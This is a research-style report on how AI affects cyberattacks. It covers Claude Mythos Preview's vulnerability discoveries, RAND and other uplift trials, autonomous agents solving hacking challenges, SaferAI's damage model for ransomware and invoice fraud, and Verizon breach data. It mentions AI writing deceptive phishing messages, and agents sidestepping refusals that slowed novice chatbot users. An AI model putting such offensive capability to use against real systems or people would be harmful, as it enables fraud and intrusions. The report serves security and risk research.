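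Developers have run fuzzing tools on important open-source software for years. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed since 2010. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

These discoveries show that the model can find flaws that older tools miss, but not that it finds everything those tools would. They are therefore better evidence for using both than for replacing one with the other. They are also weak evidence about cost. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. It paid nearly $20,000 for a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The $168 median for Zero Energy is a better estimate of what a success costs, since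 every completed run succeeded.

Mythos Preview looks less exceptional against a newer baseline. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws.

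The best evidence for his view comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, whose developers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and reported four problems that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone has already pointed to is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result does not show that those models match Mythos Preview.

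After Glasswing began, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model with the same funding might also have found many flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably fewer false reports and more accurate identification of serious flaws. These improvements are still valuable because people spend so much time checking reports.

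Comparisons with human experts rest mainly on the opinions of companies that used the model. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Neither is a controlled comparison, in which people and models search the same code with the same budget. The main changes seem to be that a fixed sum buys more skilled work and that models can turn a flaw into an exploit without an expert.

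### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the count was as follows.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
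| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the developers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The main obstacle is the time people need to check and report flaws. False alarms are a smaller problem, since the firms confirmed 94% of what they checked. The firms had checked only 1,862 of the reports, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to developers with a warning that some might be wrong. Many confirmed flaws had not reached a developer because the people doing this work could not keep up. The confirmed total includes some duplicates and some flaws that developers may never fix because the practical risk is small.

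Developers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%, by November. In May they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to a copy of the same count posted by the security project Openwall (2026). The number of reported flaws without a fix still rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Fixes sped up in the autumn. The security company VulnCheck had counted only 202 fixes five months into Glasswing, so about two thirds of the 629 came after that.

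The count understates the benefit to defenders in some respects. It leaves out any flaws that Glasswing members fixed in their own commercial products. It is also delayed, because the industry's convention gives developers about 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, so Anthropic calls published vulnerabilities a lagging indicator of what its models can do.

A fix can also help attackers until it is installed everywhere. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a patch shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was. When defenders discover more flaws, attackers therefore have more known vulnerabilities to use on unpatched machines. Dave Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, while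 a company's systems may go offline if it lets an agent change them.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. If that gap holds, models about as capable as Mythos Preview would have become downloadable around October or November 2026, and models able to solve Zero Energy would follow around May or June 2027.

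These dates are rough, because a model that catches up on benchmarks may still be less reliable in a long attack, and a large model needs expensive hardware to run. The timescale is still worrying for defenders, because most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported remained unfixed seven months after Glasswing began, and an open model could find the same flaws.

Attackers were already using weaker open models by then. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. So far, open models seem to have increased the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, while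 the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy has come only from closed models with their safeguards off.

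## Whether AI access makes less skilled people better at hacking

AISI's cyber ranges show what a model can do by itself, but many would-be attackers are people with little skill who would use AI for help. AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to run a randomised trial measuring how much AI helps such people. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and found little clear evidence that AI helped people complete a whole attack. A month after they published, some of the same researchers reported that newer models could solve the same challenges almost unaided.

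### The RAND trial

The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, some of whom knew a little about cybersecurity. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI, so the most motivated people could not choose it for themselves. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they still had to carry out most of the advice themselves.

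The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three chains, each a series of questions that led through an attack from beginning to end. Aguirre and colleagues recorded whether people completed a chain, how they did on the individual questions, and how long they took.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and the differences in completion generally weren't either.

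The harder chains are a poor test for small amounts of uplift, because when nearly everyone in both groups fails, a model that gets people halfway to a solution scores the same as one that doesn't help. The speed figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the AI group's average would include slow finishers whose counterparts without AI failed and so weren't counted, and the true gain in speed could be larger than 2.2.

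AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack. The study's design could explain part of the pattern, since fewer people probably reached the later questions, which makes an effect there harder to see.

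If the distinction is right, the two kinds of help affect different parts of the formula for expected harm. Help with getting started mainly increases the number of attackers and how often they try, while help with execution increases the chance that an attempt succeeds. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and advise companies to prepare for attackers who give up less easily.

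### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. A trial's power is the chance that it will reach that standard when AI has an effect of a given size.

Suppose that 20% of novices could complete a chain without AI and 38% could with it, and that a trial put 40 novices in each group. These figures are invented, apart from the 18-point gap. The trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 100 novices in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with the same reliability would take about 1,100 in each group, so a trial with 157 people in total was unlikely to confirm a 5-point gain.

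If the invented trial found an 18-point gap, the data would be compatible with anything from a tiny loss to a gain of about 37 points. That result would not establish whether AI helps novices. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence of greater uplift for novices as limited.

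RAND's trial was fairly large for this kind of research. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies in various fields, which had a median of 110 participants. One expert warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on others, because researchers have to restrict what participants may do to make a study possible.

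Interviewees also pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, but a developer about to release a model wants to know how well they will use it after a few years of practice. The model can change during a trial, too. An expert working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update.

### Meta's test in 2024

Two years earlier, Meta had found no significant uplift with a much weaker model. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, asked 62 Meta employees to attempt simulated attacks, first for an hour with only a search engine and then for an hour with Llama 3 405B as well. Half were experts in offensive security, and the others had technical jobs outside security. With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of an attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts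 completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was significant, and no non-expert completed a whole attack.

Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have made the model look more useful than it was. It could also have looked less useful than it was, because some participants had less time in the second hour due to meetings and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. RAND's trial avoided the problem of order by giving AI to only one of its two groups.

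Wan and colleagues also tested spear phishing, but without human attackers. Llama 3 tried to persuade another AI model, playing the victim, to do something unsafe, and an AI judge scored the conversation. Human graders also rated a small sample for persuasion, giving Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on these models, reports that the judge counted 14% of the 405B model's attempts as successful, against 24% for the much smaller 70B model. Either the larger model was worse at deception or the judge was unreliable.

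Meta tested hacking by comparing people who had AI with people who did not. For phishing, it compared Llama 3 only with other models, so the test could show whether Llama 3 was more dangerous than its rivals, but not how much it would help a human fraudster.

### Whether novices gain more than experts

The RAND and Meta results both suggest that AI helps less skilled people most, and *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence. It studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Each of 24 novices and 24 experts examined two programs, with AI for one of them, chosen at random. Novices gained understanding about 98% faster with AI, a statistically significant difference that brought them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and the AI's false answers sometimes misled them when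 they were looking for vulnerabilities.

| Study | What it measured | Less skilled people, with AI | More skilled people, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Phases of an attack completed | +22% | −6% |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Speed of those who finished | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Basque and colleagues | Understanding gained per minute | +98% | Little change |

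Only the 98% is statistically significant, and it also has limits. Basque and colleagues divided each participant's score for a written explanation by the time taken, so someone who stopped after half an hour with three points ranked above someone who earned five in an hour. Participants could read the programs but not run them, and they did not have to attack anything. The novices also had two years of experience in this work on average, so they may be more like RAND's technical participants than its beginners.

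In a large hacking contest, however, less skilled teams did worse with AI, while experienced teams were considerably more productive with it. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports these results, which come from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. The company compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The teams were not randomly assigned AI agents, so those that used them may have differed in other ways.

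The kind of AI used may explain some of the disagreement. Basque and colleagues gave participants an assistant they could use by clicking on a piece of code, which takes almost no skill. Setting up and directing an agent is harder, so teams that were already skilled probably benefited more from having one.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) found that skill with AI mattered as well as skill at hacking. The study followed 41 people who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest at a university. Among those who knew little about hacking but had used AI for security problems before, 64% had intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much AI improved people's results. It also measured experience with AI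 by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with it, so that measure partly reflects hacking experience.

Some beginners learned from the assistant. One participant with no background in hacking kept asking it to explain things, used the answers to give it new tasks, and finished second among the complete beginners. Others repeatedly pasted in a whole challenge, hoping for a better answer, but this rarely worked.

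### The same challenges with newer models

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models ran in Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands by itself. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

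This result doesn't contradict the trial, because the retest kept the challenges but changed almost everything else. The trial used 2025 models as chatbots, and refusals interrupted half of the people who had access to them. Of those people, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests. The retest used newer models that acted autonomously, so there was no novice to misunderstand their suggestions or give up. By December, OpenAI's latest models had also beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

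So much changed at once that the retest can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from removing the person. The university contest helps separate these effects, because Tang and colleagues ran agents on the same challenges and with the same models available to the human contestants. The best agent would have come second overall, after about four hours of work costing less than $100. An agent using Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, would have come fifth. These were the best of twelve combinations of model and software, and the weakest scored very little, so removing the person does not guarantee success.

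The contest records suggest that participants held the models back. They often left out information the models needed, and those who knew little about hacking kept pursuing ideas that could not work. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggested commands and typically reported the output back within 23 seconds. They were mostly passing messages between the AI and the computer, which an agent can do faster.

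Refusals also mainly affected inexperienced people. In the contest, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the chats of people new to using AI for security tasks, and the agents did not have the same problem. Safeguards that noticeably slow a novice using a chatbot may therefore do much less to stop an agent.

A biology trial that found AI gave novices little help in the laboratory seems to have become dated in a similar way. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chats and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often.

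For RAND's harder chains, the question is now whether a novice can start an agent, rather than how much AI improves the novice's performance. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people may already be able to exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. That is plausible, but researchers rather than novices ran the retest, and the targets had no defenders. The published times and costs may also be a little low because one model built on what another had left behind on a target. A criminal would still have to choose a victim, avoid detection and profit from the access.

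### The missing comparison for deception

None of the tasks in RAND's trial involved deceiving people, so the trial can't show whether AI makes a novice better at social engineering. The click-rate experiments don't show this either, because they measure how victims respond rather than how much an attacker improves. Heiding and colleagues did include emails that people had produced with AI, but those people were two of the researchers. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders and did not test whether using AI made people more persuasive.

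A direct test for social engineering would give AI to some unskilled people and not to others, and measure how well each group deceived people. One reason to expect a large effect is that writing a fluent message with a chatbot takes far less skill than carrying out its advice on an unfamiliar network. But even before AI, phishing was much easier for beginners than attacking a network, so they may have needed less help with it. The test would be difficult to run because the targets couldn't know they were being deceived, whereas RAND's participants could attack simulated targets without deceiving anyone.

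## A risk model that compares both routes with a world without AI

There is no trial of deception comparable to RAND's trial of hacking, so any comparison of the two routes must rely partly on expert judgement. SaferAI collected such judgements systematically for its December 2025 study, the source of the formula for expected harm. In it, Murray and colleagues described nine kinds of cyberattack, some starting with deception and others with an exploit, and estimated the damage each would do in a year with and without AI. Every estimate is in dollars, so readers can compare an invoice fraud with a ransomware attack, which they couldn't do using click rates and cyber range scores.

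### Choosing the attacks

The researchers began by combining types of attacker, target and method. They favoured common attacks and discarded combinations that were unrealistic or too similar to others. They rated the attackers on RAND's scale of operational capacity (OC), which runs from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Attack | Attacker | How it starts |
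|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | OC1, one amateur | Phishing |
| Data theft and extortion | OC2, one to three people | Bought passwords |
| Selling access to other criminals | OC2, one to three people | Phishing that installs password-stealing software |
| Denial of service | OC3, about ten professionals | A flood of internet traffic |
| Ransomware, small company | OC3, about ten people | Exploit of public-facing software |
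| Ransomware, large company | OC3, about ten people | Exploit of public-facing software |
| Sabotage of a smaller power company | OC4, leading state hackers | Zero-day exploit |
| Sabotage of a large power company | OC4, leading state hackers | Zero-day exploit |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | OC5, top state unit | Malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The researchers also kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the share of scenarios with uplift does not measure how much cybercrime AI affects overall.

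### Estimating the damage without AI

To divide each attack into stages, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 categories, such as initial access and lateral movement. They included a stage only if failing at it would end the attack, so an attacker has to succeed at every one:

Chance of success = chance of stage 1 × chance of stage 2 if stage 1 worked × chance of stage 3 if stage 2 worked × …

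They then put everything into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which. The arrows run from an AI model's benchmark score to the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each stage and the damage, so entering a higher score can change all of these.

The third step was to estimate each quantity without AI. Murray and colleagues published their full inputs for only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people rents ransomware from a larger criminal group and attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang typically gets in through a known vulnerability that the company has not patched, then steals and encrypts the company's data.

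To estimate how many such gangs exist, the researchers started with about 700 individuals and groups that rent ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 80 of those gangs attacked companies of the size being modeled, and that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attacks start with an exploited vulnerability, so they estimated that there are roughly 10 such gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

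The number of attempts is just as uncertain. The researchers estimated 150 a year per gang from the working time available, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need to succeed to stay motivated, then settled on 200. The estimate of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed, but the probabilities of the stages in the finished baseline multiply to only 6.4%. Using that rate would have given about 550 attempts.

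A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 in this baseline. Recovery costs $650,000, and the other $165,000 is the expected ransom, based on a 30% chance of paying $550,000. Multiplying the four factors, with the damage rounded to $0.8 million, gives $102 million a year.

The ransom and recovery costs are based largely on a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, and criminals were already using AI by then. If AI had already raised those costs, the study would understate AI's effect.

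### From benchmark scores to damage

The fourth step was to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI examined more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether agents can find, exploit and patch real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. SaferAI used the scores for finding flaws, which it considered the hardest of the three tasks.

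In SaferAI's method, an AI model's score is the hardest task it can solve, so the tasks must be ranked by difficulty. BountyBench had no reliable ranking, so the researchers used language models to create one. Real agents can solve harder tasks while failing easier ones. The best agent they knew of had found the flaws ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder.

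In the fifth step, experts estimated how well an attacker would do with an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. The process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for a single scenario, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

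The human experts therefore worked only on the ransomware attack against a small company. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with the humans.

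The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Each round uses only one expert's ranges, so a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with those of other experts. The results show how likely different amounts of damage are.

### The ransomware attack with AI

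The table shows the most likely value for each factor, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets. The estimates in the AI columns come from the simulated experts. "AI of late 2025" combines Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score with the BountyBench score of an agent using OpenAI's o3, and "saturated" means an AI that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Execution means running the attacker's code on the victim's machines, and privilege escalation means gaining administrator rights.

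| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Initial access | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Execution | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Privilege escalation | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Lateral movement | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
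| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The first total in the bottom row is not comparable with the other two, so the $1 million difference between the first two totals does not measure the damage that late-2025 AI adds. The $102 million is the product of the most likely values, while the other two totals are the most common results of the simulation. A small share of simulated outcomes are extremely expensive, and the most common result lies far below the average. Multiplying the most likely values in every column, including the stages left out of the table, gives roughly $104 million without AI, $260 million with late-2025 AI and $590 million with saturated AI. On that rough but consistent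 basis, late-2025 AI multiplies the damage by about 2.5 and saturated AI by about 5.7.

To divide this increase between the factors, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, which in this case reduces to a simple formula:

A factor's share = log(increase in that factor) ÷ log(total increase)

A better chance of success accounts for about 59% of the increase from late-2025 AI when the formula is applied to the most likely values. More gangs account for 20%, higher damage for 13% and more attempts for 8%. At saturation, the share from a better chance of success falls to 46% and the share from more gangs rises to 33%. Murray and colleagues apply the formula to averages, so their shares can differ.

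The human experts gave several reasons why some factors might change little. A newcomer to ransomware needs criminal contacts and a reputation as well as skill, and the group LockBit demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. AI could save a gang a lot of technical work, but more attacks might attract attention. Ransoms depend mostly on what a company can afford.

In the human experts' estimates, initial access was the second-largest obstacle for attackers both without AI and with late-2025 AI. At saturation it became less important, while privilege escalation and lateral movement became comparatively harder. If these estimates are right, a company's internal defences will matter more as AI gets better at exploits.

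### The invoice fraud with AI

The main phishing scenario is much simpler. An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 researches a small company or regional bank, gets into an employee's mailbox by phishing, and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. The researchers cite a man who redirected $470,000 by posing as an employee of a construction company. The fraud requires no lateral movement, so it can fail at fewer stages.

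Of the nine attacks, this one had the largest proportional increase in damage with late-2025 AI. The simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personal emails and to collect and process information about targets. The expected damage rose again at saturation. At both levels of AI, the number of attacks also increased most for the fraud and for the extortion scheme that starts with bought passwords.

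Both volume and the chance of success contributed to the increase in the fraud scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest factor in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts expected attackers to hold back for fear of the police. This is a little surprising for phishing, since the email experiments showed that AI can produce more messages cheaply.

Murray and colleagues presented the phishing results as charts, without the detailed inputs they gave for ransomware, so readers can see how the fraud ranks but can't check the assumptions behind the ranking. The largest proportional increase also isn't necessarily the largest increase in dollars, as the earlier invented example of phishing and exploits showed.

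### Results across the nine attacks

Late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The size of the increase did not consistently depend on the attackers' skill, and none of the four factors contributed most in every scenario. The researchers found that AI helped attackers most with execution, impact (the final harm, such as encrypting files) and initial access. The effect on these stages varied between scenarios, and in some, AI apparently made initial access less likely to succeed.

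The results also did not clearly show that AI would let ransomware gangs move on to bigger victims. The number of gangs attacking small companies increased, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for power companies were mixed.

The two attacks without uplift were espionage by a top state unit and ransomware against a large company. In both, the expected damage was lower with late-2025 AI than without any AI. The simulated experts thought current tools would slow these attackers down or mislead them, but they acknowledged that a top state unit could probably limit such problems. These problems are a weak reason to expect less damage, because skilled attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help.

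The second reason is statistical. The researchers calculate the average of quantities such as the number of attackers with this formula:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the lowest number of attackers is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10 and the expected damage falls by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges like this, so at least part of the apparent benefit to victims is an artefact of this narrowing.

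### Hacking tests as a guide to deception

Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive anyone. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say they found no suitable benchmark for social engineering. They assumed that progress in hacking gives some indication of progress elsewhere, so their phishing estimates are much less reliable than their estimates for exploits.

The same problem appears in the ransomware scenario. The researchers used Cybench to predict whether a victim would pay, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files. The human experts disagreed more about this step than about most others. Some thought a strong AI might negotiate better, but many found it hard to draw any conclusion from a hacking puzzle. The simulated experts' most likely value for this step rose from 30% to 34% with late-2025 AI and returned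 to 30% at saturation.

In their discussion, the human experts also heard a reason why hacking scores may be getting worse at predicting a model's skill at deception. Earlier language models learned mostly by predicting text, so a model that was good at coding tended to be good at negotiating too. Newer models get much more training on tasks such as coding and mathematics, and can improve at those without becoming better writers. The test results for Claude Mythos Preview fit this explanation, since it improved far more at exploits than at running influence campaigns.

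A model with a low hacking score can still be useful for phishing. The small open-weight models in the TU Braunschweig experiment probably couldn't solve difficult hacking puzzles, yet their tailored emails clearly outperformed generic ones. AI's help with phishing may therefore come mostly at the low end of the benchmark scale, with models that solve harder puzzles adding little. The large increase for invoice fraud with late-2025 AI is plausible, but there is much less evidence for the further increase at benchmark saturation.

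### Human and simulated experts

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and always within 15%. But for quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large. If the same bias affected the estimates for invoice fraud, where the number of attacks rose sharply, the study may have understated AI's effect on phishing.

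The human estimates are not a reliable standard, though. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognised they might be wrong. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were probably far too confident.

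*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests AI-simulated panels more directly, as a method of estimating risk. It also cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios agreed moderately with people's but tended to be higher. The estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts were instead lower than people's, so no simple correction would make such panels match human ones.

In a discussion of SaferAI's post, a commenter argued that asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate than multiplying dozens of narrow estimates. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a detailed model shows where they disagree. The commenter objected that experts could agree on every narrow question and still reject the total, because they disagreed with how the researchers had built the model. SaferAI had not tested the two approaches against each other but hoped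 to use both.

SaferAI has also yet to check its results against real losses in incident data. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. Even then, comparing deception with exploits requires caution, because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, which starts with an exploit.

SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers by pointing to nuclear safety. A 1975 American study of reactor accidents drew heavy criticism, and regulators partly rejected it in 1979. But it had correctly identified seemingly minor failures as a major source of risk, and such failures led to the accident at Three Mile Island that year. The example supports writing assumptions down so that others can correct them. It is less reassuring about forecasts of crime, because criminals, unlike reactor parts,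 change their methods in response to defences.

### Newer models and missing attacks

The study's "AI of late 2025" was already somewhat dated when the study appeared, because the BountyBench leaderboard lacked the newest models. By December 2026, AI agents had completed AISI's hardest cyber range, so the saturated column is probably a better guide to the leading models than the middle one. However, two models that solve every benchmark task get the same score, even if one is much better at attacking a real network. SaferAI says relying on two benchmarks is probably the study's main limitation, and is working on adding cyber ranges, records of what models do during tests, and incident reports.

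The estimates of the number of attempts may also not hold for more capable agents. The lowest baseline estimate, 150 a year, was based on about five person-days of work per attempt. Even at saturation, the simulated experts expected only about 250. An agent that does most of the work cheaply could remove much of this labor constraint. The gang would still have to avoid the police and negotiate with its victims. But if it made 1,000 attempts a year instead of 250, with everything else unchanged, the damage would be four times as high.

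The study holds defences constant, but defenders improve too. In the first BountyBench tests, Stanford CRFM found that two commercial agents were better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Faster patching would reduce the damage from exploits more than the damage from invoice fraud, which doesn't need a software flaw.

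The nine scenarios also leave out some of the worst possible attacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* develops a separate risk model for AI that helps attackers create worms, which are malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Its examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which damaged data around the world in 2017. Both spread by exploiting software flaws, so omitting such attacks probably makes the exploit route look less dangerous than it is.

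## What breach records show and how much is due to AI

Researchers can use breach records to check expert estimates like SaferAI's against what attackers did. One of the largest collections is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, an American telecommunications company. Verizon gathers cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate intrusions. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

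For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way breaches began, accounting for 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier. Abuse of credentials, such as logging in with a stolen password, fell from 22% to 13%, while phishing stayed at 16%. Another 6% involved pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to talk the victim into something, often by phone.

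Phishing and pretexting together started about 22% of breaches, so attackers got in through software more often than through deception. Verizon writes that pretexting had roughly the same share the year before, so deception held steady while exploits gained 11 percentage points. These shares measure how common each route is, not how much harm it does. The 2025 ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost about £1.9 billion, counts the same as a breach at a small shop.

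### Why the 31% does not measure AI's effect

The 31% figure covers every recent breach that began with an exploit, whether or not AI was involved, but some news coverage attributed all of it to AI. For example, the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) said that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), made the mistake easier. It presented the 31% as a finding about "an AI world" and said that AI was shrinking the time defenders have from months to hours, although it also mentioned that the data predate the latest models. The report itself concludes more cautiously that AI has mainly helped attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, and its methods section leaves proof of causation to randomised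 trials.

The newest models cannot be the explanation, because the data end more than five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers had AI in 2025, but the models they could use were much weaker at building exploits.

Verizon also changed how it counts breaches, which affects the comparison with the year before. It added pretexting to its list of ways attackers get in, and some of the breaches now filed there would previously have counted as credential abuse. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16%. The change explains three of the nine points that credential abuse lost, but it doesn't explain why exploits rose.

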